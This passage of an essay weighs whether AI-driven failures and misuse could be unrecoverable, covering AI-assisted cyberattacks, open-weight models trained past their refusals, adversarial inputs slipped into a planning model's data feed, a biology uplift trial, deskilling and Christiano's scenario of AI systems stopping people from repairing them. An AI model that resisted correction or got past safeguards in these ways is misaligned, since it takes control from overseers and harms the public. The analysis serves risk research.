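In the shared-fault example, the odd run of market and weather data arrives by accident. Suppose instead that a commodity trader has bet on falling grain prices. The planning model has open weights, so the trader downloads a copy, tries strange inputs until one makes it cut orders, and slips that input into the shared data feed. The trader works alone and wants cheap grain for a week, not a blackout. But if operators block that input, the trader can search the copy for another.

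Sceptics claim that nothing works against repair when AI systems fail by accident. That claim doesn't cover mass misuse, because each misuser is a small adversarial optimizer. Sceptics can instead argue that misusers rarely work together, that most of them want money, and that defenders have the same tools. This argument works fairly well for computer crime but much less well for engineered pathogens.

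### How attackers used AI in 2026

ARTEX is a free program in which several AI agents work together to find weaknesses in a computer network. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to one of their choice. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security tests. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an advisory from 13 November. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. The program also lets people with little technical skill attack several organisations at once. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

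Other parts of the advisory are less certain. The original text said a second campaign had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the later wording, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach from the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that nobody knows how many belong to criminals, and that the FBI names no hospital or government department that attackers definitely breached.

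Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) followed three days later. Google's researchers found a server on which AI models worked out which flaw a new patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). A security patch, unlike a patch for an accidental fault, also shows attackers which flaw to target in every system that hasn't installed it, and organisations typically take weeks to patch fully.

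Attackers also adapt to avoid detection. The operators of one political influence campaign told their models to add typing errors so that posts wouldn't sound automated. The intrusion tools can change tactics depending on how a target responds. For now they are fast but noisy, which makes them easier to catch. The second step in the sceptics' argument, that failures stay visible, therefore still partly holds, though Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

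The attackers don't seem to be working together. The server that Google found also held programs for removing other attackers' access to the same victims. This rivalry does little to help the victims, who still have an intruder. Attackers can also benefit from one another's work without a common plan, since anyone who publishes an improved version of a free tool makes it available to all of them.

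Most of this misuse is ordinary crime done faster. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says attackers still mostly go after known flaws that organisations haven't fixed. The harm is serious but falls far short of the collapse of a society.

### Whether thieves could bring down an economy

The groups that Google saw testing these tools want money, except the suspected Chinese espionage groups, which want secrets. Thieves need working banks, so as a group they have reason to stop well short of causing a collapse. But each thief does so little of the damage that none has much reason to hold back.

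In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom lists several ways technology could make a civilisation fragile. In one, which he calls a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. His example is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. By "devastating" he means at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

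Suppose a fraudster earns $50,000 a year and does $500,000 of damage, counting stolen money, extra security and lost trust. If that damage falls evenly on the 50 million users of a payment system, each loses one cent, including the fraudster. With 10,000 such fraudsters, the damage is $5 billion a year and each user loses $100, but every fraudster is still far better off continuing.

Halving world output would take far more fraud than this. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so at $500,000 each, halving it would take about 110 million fraudsters, or about one person in 75. Fewer might be enough if people abandoned online payments once fraud passed some level. Even so, Bostrom notes that global warming is a problem only because so many people drive cars and cut down trees. Fraud has much less appeal than driving, because it carries a risk of prison and most people think it is wrong.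 Mass misuse for money therefore seems unlikely to reach even Bostrom's threshold, which he set below existential catastrophe.

The grain trader is a harder case for sceptics. The trader also wants only money, but exploits a fault that thousands of systems share, and so can cause a cascade without wanting one, with harm far greater than the gain. However, the trader has no reason to prolong the cascade, so once it starts, it is much like an accidental one.

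### Many people, each with a small chance

Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few people would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. He calls the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". They may be fanatics, extortionists or severely deluded people, and he thinks any large population contains some.

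A technology that does more damage per attack can leave civilisation vulnerable even if it is harder to use. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people would need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb. He thinks most cities might survive in that world. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions in a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

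Suppose that 1,000 people could each cause a severe event, and that each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, which leaves about a 10% chance of at least one event that year. With 10,000 people, the chance of at least one event is about 63%.

| People able to cause a severe event | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Average wait |
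|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% | 1 year |

None of these people has to cooperate with any other. Each row is also based on the assumption that they act independently, which is probably wrong because one attack could make others either less or more likely. Governments would crack down after the first event, while Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea.

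The table shows how risk grows with the number of capable people, but nobody knows the real numbers. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology lies ahead, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is heading towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

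A severe event also need not be existential. Suppose one in 1,000 severe events leads to an existential catastrophe. With 1,000 capable people, the risk of existential catastrophe is about one in 10,000 a year, or 1% a century. With 10,000 people, it is about 10% a century. If only one severe event in a million led to existential catastrophe, 10,000 people would create a risk of about one in 10,000 a century. So the kind of event matters at least as much as the number of people who could cause it.

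Breadth matters differently in mass misuse than in correlated error. If an attack needs only one copy of a model, its harm isn't breadth-driven under the first section's test. But wide availability increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, and so the chance that someone does.

### A release that nobody can undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can run it on private computers and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. The institute also lists benefits of open weights, such as keeping data private and allowing some kinds of safety research.

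The history of ARTEX, which is software rather than a model, shows how little a withdrawal achieves. Its developer took the original down on 8 October 2026 after reports of misuse, but the FBI found that people could still get modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. Analysts found that attackers' ARTEX installations most often used cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some attackers also steal other people's access to commercial models. Google's subsidiary Mandiant saw cases in which the fraudulent charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped them.

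Since defenders can't recall an open-weight model, they have to fix whatever it could be used to attack. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw in a million servers. A company that controlled the model could perhaps stop most of this misuse with one change. If the weights are public, the owners have to fix every server. If they fix 99% of them, 10,000 are still open to attack, and an automated tool can search for them.

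How long defenders have depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

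AISI considers the result from the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so these tests don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI didn't adjust its setup to get the most out of the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than it measured.

The lag may also have grown since. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It did better on cyber tasks than any earlier open model but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards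 didn't stop the testers from using it for attacks.

For mass misuse, a model's price matters as well as its capability. AISI estimated that one full attempt at a long attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was clearly weaker on these attacks, but $1,000 would pay for about 840 attempts with it, compared with 12 with the closed models. A criminal looking for poorly defended targets may not need a stronger model.

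### What defenders gain from the same models

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and they usually get the strongest models first. Suppose a new closed model can find 100 flaws in a widely used program, and the program's makers use it to fix a quarter of the remaining flaws each month. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, about 32 flaws are left for attackers. If it appears after seven months, about 13 are left. A lag of a few months can therefore greatly reduce the number of flaws attackers can exploit, but only if the makers start early and their customers install the fixes.

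Google uses its own and other leading models to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Hultquist argues that defenders will fall behind unless they adopt AI agents. Google sells such defences, so it benefits from this advice, but the reasoning is sound. Defenders often have the program's source code, which attackers may lack, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it.

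It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Google found that both newly disclosed flaws and the programs that exploit them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Some of the extra disclosures may come from defenders who found the flaws first. Attackers used 22 previously unknown flaws in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, which suggests that AI is helping them too.

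Attackers can also wear defenders out without planning to. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, people posted hundreds of AI-written attack programs that didn't work, and security researchers had to check each one. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that during a surge of attacks some organisations may not get immediate help from their preferred specialists. If enough attackers strike in the same month, the number of specialists limits recovery.

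Even then, the sceptics have a reasonable case that society would recover from computer crime. Most attacks leave the equipment intact, and a criminal who brought down the grid would lose the electricity and networks needed to continue. Some attacks could damage machinery, and a hostile state might want that, but a planned attack by a state isn't mass misuse.

### Why a pathogen is the hardest case

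An engineered pathogen spreads without help from its maker, so an outbreak would continue even if the person who released it were arrested or changed their mind. It doesn't need electricity or a network, so the breakdown of society wouldn't stop it either.

Defenders also can't stop an outbreak by switching off a system or restoring an earlier version. They have to detect the disease, isolate the sick, and develop, make and deliver a vaccine or treatment while cases grow. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a million new cases in the 20th round of infection. Immunity and caution would slow the spread, but each week of delay would still make the outbreak harder to contain.

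A pathogen can adapt to countermeasures even though it has no aims. When most people are immune to one variant, a mutant that escapes their immunity spreads faster than the others. Selection can therefore make a vaccine less effective, as an adversary might, without anyone searching for a way around it.

This is a strong objection to the claim that people would recover because no opponent is behind the failure, but it doesn't show that a pandemic would be existential. Bostrom assumes a biological agent that could kill billions, without trying to show that anyone could make one. Even if a disease killed 90% of people, about 800 million would survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-18th century. Isolated communities might escape it completely.

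AI makes this more likely only if it helps people who otherwise couldn't produce such a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether it does, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the developers' safety filters off.

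Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there is no sign that AI helped people finish. It did seem to help them get further. About 69% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though that difference could be chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

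In the earlier example of 1,000 people, if AI raised each person's yearly chance of causing a severe event by a factor of 1.4, the chance of at least one event a year would rise from about 10% to 13%. At a factor of 2.62, the top of the range, it would be about 23%. These estimates are rough because the trial measured success on separate tasks, not on a whole project. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and were given the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

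The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They warn against using its result as an estimate of the worst case.

Models have also improved since the trial. GPT-5 was among the newest models tested, and participants could use it for only the last two weeks. By April 2026, people could download a model of roughly the same general ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform experts with doctorates on questions about solving laboratory problems, but the trial suggests that novices don't easily turn this kind of knowledge into practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because videos show people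 what to do with their hands. People who already have laboratory training might gain more from AI, but the trial didn't include them.

Nobody can recall a pathogen or an open-weight model after its release, so the most useful controls work before then. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring of staff in some biological laboratories. He also proposes that a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, so that people can't buy machines to make their own. Someone with a capable model would then still need DNA from a supplier who could refuse the order.

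## Could reliance on AI destroy the ability to repair?

Engineers were able to restart the Spanish grid in 2025 and rewrite Microsoft's gateway software in 2026 because they knew how those systems worked. If AI did such work for long enough, the people who know how to do it might retire or get out of practice, and others might never learn it. Society might then be unable to survive a failure that it could survive today.

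Some writers expect reliance on AI to lead to a collapse that nobody can repair, while others expect it to leave people without influence over a world in which everything still works.

### When nobody can take the work back

Paul Christiano doesn't say when society would become unable to recover from many automated systems failing together, or how anyone would recognise that point. An example with invented numbers shows how a country could pass it without noticing.

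Suppose a country has 1,000 people who can schedule power stations and food deliveries by hand when it adopts the planning model in the shared-fault example. It stops training new ones, and 8% of those who remain leave each year. In an emergency, 300 of them would be enough to keep basic supplies moving.

| Years since training stopped | Schedulers left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 659 |
| 10 | 434 |
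| 15 | 286 |
| 20 | 189 |
| 30 | 82 |

The country drops below 300 schedulers in the 15th year, but the shops are still full and the model may be more reliable than ever. The real threshold would be less sharp, because 290 schedulers could do nearly as much as 300, and many would be out of practice long before they left. If people had also repaired every small failure promptly, as Christiano expects, nothing would have prompted anyone to count the schedulers.

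However, his claim rests partly on AI systems resisting repair. In his AXRP interview with Filan, he named two obstacles, the lack of other options and the AI systems' power to stop people. The lack of other options could make a failure unrecoverable even if no system resisted repair. The systems' power to stop people matters only if they use it, which would make them adversarial optimizers.

Christiano was describing a world where machines do virtually all the important mental work. In his default picture of failure, a very rich person gives instructions that never lead to anything, and can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible. He guessed that AI would take only one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. At that speed, most of the skilled people would still be around when something went wrong. In the example, 659 of the 1,000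 schedulers remain after five years.

In such a fast transition, people would lose the ability to repair things mainly because the work had changed beyond their understanding. Christiano suggests in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that a person who puts an AI system to work today often has to understand the subject quite well, but that AI could take over that step too. Nobody would then have learned how the new arrangement worked, so there would be no old skill to recover.

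### Systems that have outgrown their replacements

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim reaches a similar conclusion about technology in general, and his argument doesn't depend on AI. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, societies will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

He begins with a simple formula. Suppose a system has *N* parts and needs all of them. If part *i* fails in a given year with probability *F*ᵢ, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the system fails that year is:

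1 − (1 − *F*₁) × (1 − *F*₂) × … × (1 − *F*ₙ), with one bracket for each of the *N* parts.

If each part has an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, a system that needs all ten of its parts has about a 1% chance of failing that year. With 100 parts the chance is 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 63%, although each part is as reliable as before.

Manheim uses farming as an example. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour when one of these failed. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on distant servers. If the servers went down, a corn farm might be unable to run its irrigation, and a dairy might not know what feed it had in stock. He thinks the risk is probably not critical yet.

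The formula applies only when the system needs every part and has no backups. If each of the 1,000 parts had an independent, equally reliable backup, the yearly chance of failure would fall from 63% to about 0.1%. But a part and its backup can fail together, as when two AI models share errors. If one failure in ten also disabled the backup, the yearly chance would be nearly 10%.

Manheim lists three assumptions and says that his hypothesis would be wrong if any one of them were false:

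1. New technology keeps making at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, more efficient and less resilient.
2. Economic growth doesn't create such abundance that people can easily afford robust systems.
3. Weaknesses stay hard enough to find that some failures come as a surprise.

AI could undermine the last two. Models that find flaws in software already make some hidden weaknesses easier to identify, and cheap AI labour could make a lot of spare capacity affordable. Manheim would reply that fierce competition might absorb the surplus from cheap labour. He also argues that firms spend too little on resilience, because the most a firm can lose is its own existence, while its failure may cost everyone else far more.

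According to Manheim, a fragile society would collapse only if three other conditions also held. Its complex systems must have no simpler replacement, failures must be rare enough that people build far beyond what they can maintain or replace, and failures must either spread or share a cause. He has some evidence that failures can share a cause. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory.

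The condition about simpler replacements is harder to show. Manheim points out that farms discard old equipment and lose techniques when older workers leave. A fault may also stay hidden until society is four or five steps past the last safe version. But an emergency system only has to keep people alive while others make repairs, which takes far fewer parts than a modern economy uses.

Manheim's point about rare failures seems stronger. Moderate spending on safety makes failures less frequent, so systems grow larger and more connected between failures, and staff get less practice at recovery. He also notes that people in an organisation often compensate for fragile technology, and that automation increasingly removes them from the process.

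### Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis puts more weight on politics and trust. She assumes that several kinds of AI system each do local damage, which spreads along particular connections between the economy, politics and the military. These harms then reinforce one another, and society becomes steadily less able to correct them.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch so many people that citizens censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and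 a Chinese-led one, with separate technology and finance.

The collapse then runs as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, crash.
3. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Errors in AI systems that had seemed minor get worse under the unusual conditions and spread to healthcare and communications.
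5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

At the decisive moment in this scenario, an adversary orchestrates an attack on the grids. That attack is much larger than the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh's general account requires. If the trigger has to be that large, the years of accumulated damage contribute less to the outcome than her hypothesis suggests.

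She expects critics to object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a disruption can reach every country within weeks. But world output passed its 2019 level in 2021, so the pandemic is poor evidence that a connected world can't recover.

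Even with enough engineers, a country in this scenario could lose much of its institutional capacity, because repair also requires people to trust one another. Residents who distrust official announcements may ignore a request to save electricity, which would make a grid harder to restart, and governments that distrust their neighbours may refuse to share power or spare parts.

### Losing influence without a collapse

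*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anything breaking. It observes that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of its income has gone to workers. Companies pay wages because they need people's labour, and they make what people want because people have those wages to spend.

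Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did people's work more cheaply, people would lose their wages, and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. People could try to protect themselves through politics, but the companies that gained from replacing them would have more and more money to influence politicians and public opinion.

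In the milder version of this future, people might stay comfortable. The economy would grow quickly, but most of its activity would serve purposes unrelated to people. In the harsher version, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many couldn't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues note that even cruel societies of the past depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Collapse was therefore a kind of correction, but a society that ran on AI labour could neglect people's needs and carry on. If its citizens couldn't change it, it would be an unrecoverable dystopia in Toby Ord's sense, which engineering skill couldn't fix.

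*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a stage on the way there, which it calls "irreversible entanglement". In its account, competition pushes firms to hand more decisions to AI, and firms then need still more AI to keep pace. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to regain control. People give up power through many small decisions that each save time or money, without any AI system seizing it.

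Hendrycks and colleagues compare reliance on AI to reliance on power grids, which societies can't switch off without immense harm. But people have depended on electricity for about a century without forgetting how to repair the grid, because running it has kept many engineers employed. Dependence on AI would destroy the ability to repair only if AI also took over the maintenance, which Hendrycks and colleagues would need to argue separately.

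### How capable the AI has to be

These arguments need very different kinds of AI, and some don't depend on breadth alone:

| Argument | What prevents repair | AI required | Role of adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nobody can replace the failed systems, and surviving ones may resist | AI that does nearly all important mental work | Partly necessary |
| Manheim | Complex systems have no simpler replacement | None in particular | None |
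| Kasirzadeh | Damaged institutions can't absorb a shock | AI that replaces many workers, well short of superintelligence | Attackers set off the example |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People lack the money and power to change anything | AI that outcompetes people at almost everything | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Removing the AI would itself cause collapse | AI that can manage departments and supply chains | None |

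Only Manheim's argument clearly applies to the AI most firms use now. Kulveit and colleagues call their scenario incremental because AI improves gradually in it, but by the end AI is better than people at nearly every kind of mental work.

Less capable AI can still cause a smaller loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A city that can no longer deliver food has lost control of something vital, even if the failed software has no goals of its own. The paper adds that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. In the shared-fault example, supermarkets lose control of their orders on the first morning. The country loses much more if it can no longer replace the ordering system.

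### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), examined whether using AI affects how well doctors perform without it. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, according to Becker's ASC Review's *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills*. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

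The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, and afterwards the doctors used it for some examinations and not for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before its arrival with the three months after. The Hospitalist gives the results:

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
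| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

When working without AI, doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per 100 than they had before they started using it. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 fewer, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

This was an observational study, so other explanations are possible. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more. The examinations with AI also found fewer adenomas than those done before AI was introduced. If the tool helps doctors at all, this suggests that something else changed too, such as the patients or the time available for each patient.

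Even if AI caused the whole drop, three months is a short time to forget a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have become less watchful. Budzyń and colleagues describe a possible effect on doctors' behaviour, which could be much easier to reverse than lost knowledge. To test this, researchers would have to take the AI away for several months and see whether detection improved.

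AI may also stop programmers from learning a skill in the first place. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library, about half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group had finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

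This is worrying because repair consists largely of finding errors. But the trial measured one short session, and the programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code, so the effect seems to depend heavily on how people use AI.

Skills also disappear if firms stop hiring beginners. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to start early, because firms and students will stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The study's payroll data can't fully separate the effect of AI from other causes, and a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found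 that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours.

A 13% fall is also much smaller than the complete halt in the scheduler example. If an occupation recruited 13% fewer beginners every year for 40 years, it would end up about 13% smaller than otherwise. That would matter for some services, but the country would still have people who knew the work.

### Being out of practice and losing know-how

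People who perform worse without a tool may recover quickly. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, although they rarely did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. A refresher course could probably restore much of this ability, because the pilots had learned these skills before and instructors still teach them.

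Society loses know-how when the people who have it leave and nobody has written enough down. This happened with Fogbank, a classified material that the US government made for nuclear warheads until the late 1980s. When the government needed more around 2000, it had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. Engineers took years to make Fogbank again. They found that the process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original staff had never recognised.

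Fogbank gives some support to both sides. A wealthy state lost a skill within about a decade of stopping production and didn't notice until it needed the skill. It got the skill back, but only because it could wait years while the rest of the economy worked normally. A country trying to relearn how to schedule its food deliveries wouldn't have that long.

The endoscopists and pilots were at most out of practice, and the programmers hadn't yet learned the skill. None of these studies shows that a society has lost know-how because of AI, but they suggest how the loss could start. People who are out of practice are poor teachers, and beginners who never struggle with a task may not become experts.

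### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out the public. He says that in their scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI.

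He also expects AI to spread at different speeds because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

His charge is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and sees the danger as a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. She also includes resistance to surveillance, though governments in her account respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues directly ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that people might not, because the firms that benefit would gain influence over the state. But their scenarios do treat failed resistance as the normal outcome, and nobody has shown that resistance would fail.

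Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either. He concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, that governments may suppress a revolt and entrench the existing order, and that conflict over AI could be violent. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier traps may not escape this one. Strikes or riots could even make a breakdown harder to repair by keeping engineers from their work.

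Uneven adoption seems to be the part of his argument most useful for thinking about repair. If some countries restrict AI or protect jobs, they will keep people who can do the work by hand, and those people could train others. But these countries would also face the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and the safeguard would last only as long as they resisted it.

### The shared-fault example twenty years later

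Suppose the unusual run of market and weather data arrives 20 years after the country in the earlier example stopped training schedulers. Supermarkets still notice within a day, and operators can still switch the model off. But they then need another way to order food and schedule power, and only 189 of the original 1,000 schedulers are left.

A crude rule might be enough to keep food supplied. A supermarket could repeat its orders from the same week last year, which takes no expertise if someone has kept a copy. There would be shortages and waste, but most people would eat. The rule would also avoid the fault, because it doesn't use the live data that caused the model to fail.

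Electricity is harder, because last year's schedule wouldn't keep the grid balanced. Operators would need simpler software that still ran on current machines, and staff who had practised using it. North American grid operators already have to train every year in restoring the grid, which is a sensible fallback whether or not AI normally does the scheduling.

If each of the 189 trained four new schedulers, the country would have 945 after one round of training. If stocks lasted a month, a two-week round would be fast enough, but a year-long round would be too slow.

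The cheapest protection is to maintain the skill before a failure. The country could keep 300 schedulers by training 24 people a year, enough to replace the 8% who leave. But the schedulers would also need regular practice without the model, and a firm that paid for this would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Regulators would probably have to require this practice, as they do for grid restoration.

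A failure also isn't likely just because society couldn't survive it. One commenter on Christiano's essay observed that the world may already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but nobody expects this because the leaders would have to coordinate and most have little to gain. Another commenter replied that something similar happened in China in the early 20th century, when many military commanders became warlords without any strong arrangement among themselves.

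The comparison with coups works better for AI systems that seek influence than for the shared-fault example. Copies of the planning model can fail together because of a common flaw and a common data feed, without deciding anything or expecting to gain. The rate of unrepairable failures is the rate of joint failures multiplied by the share that are beyond repair. If a joint failure happens once in 27 years, as it did for ten operators that shared a tenth of their failures, and one such failure in 100 is beyond repair, the chance of an unrepairable failure within a century is about 4%. If lost skills raised the share beyond repair to one in ten, the chance would be about 31%. If the operators then used more varied models and made joint failures ten times rarer, it would fall back to about 4%, even if nobody relearned the old skills.

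## Would a collapse be permanent?

A failure that survivors can never repair may still not be permanent. Even if they can't restart the power grid, their descendants may build another one. An existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss, so even if sceptics' earlier arguments fail, they can still argue that some people would survive a worldwide collapse and humanity would have thousands of years to rebuild.

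To test this, consider the worst case of the shared-fault example, in which grids, payments and food deliveries fail in every country, repairs never catch up, and most people die.

### Would anyone survive?

Luisa Rodriguez examined this in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. She counts civilisation as collapsed if nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, water, industrial farming and government, fail together for more than six months. She then judges the chance of extinction within about a generation after three imagined catastrophes:

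| Deaths at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and a severe change in climate, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and a more severe but temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

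The first case is closest to the shared-fault example, because a software failure leaves roads and power stations standing. Rodriguez doubts that this case would cause a worldwide collapse, since she expects four billion people to keep at least some regions running. If civilisation did collapse, she expects only tens of millions to survive indefinitely, by hunting, gathering and subsistence farming. About 99% of today's population would then be dead, but humanity would be far from extinct.

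She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A group of 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, but one bad harvest or epidemic could wipe out a group that small.

She is optimistic in large part because survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000.

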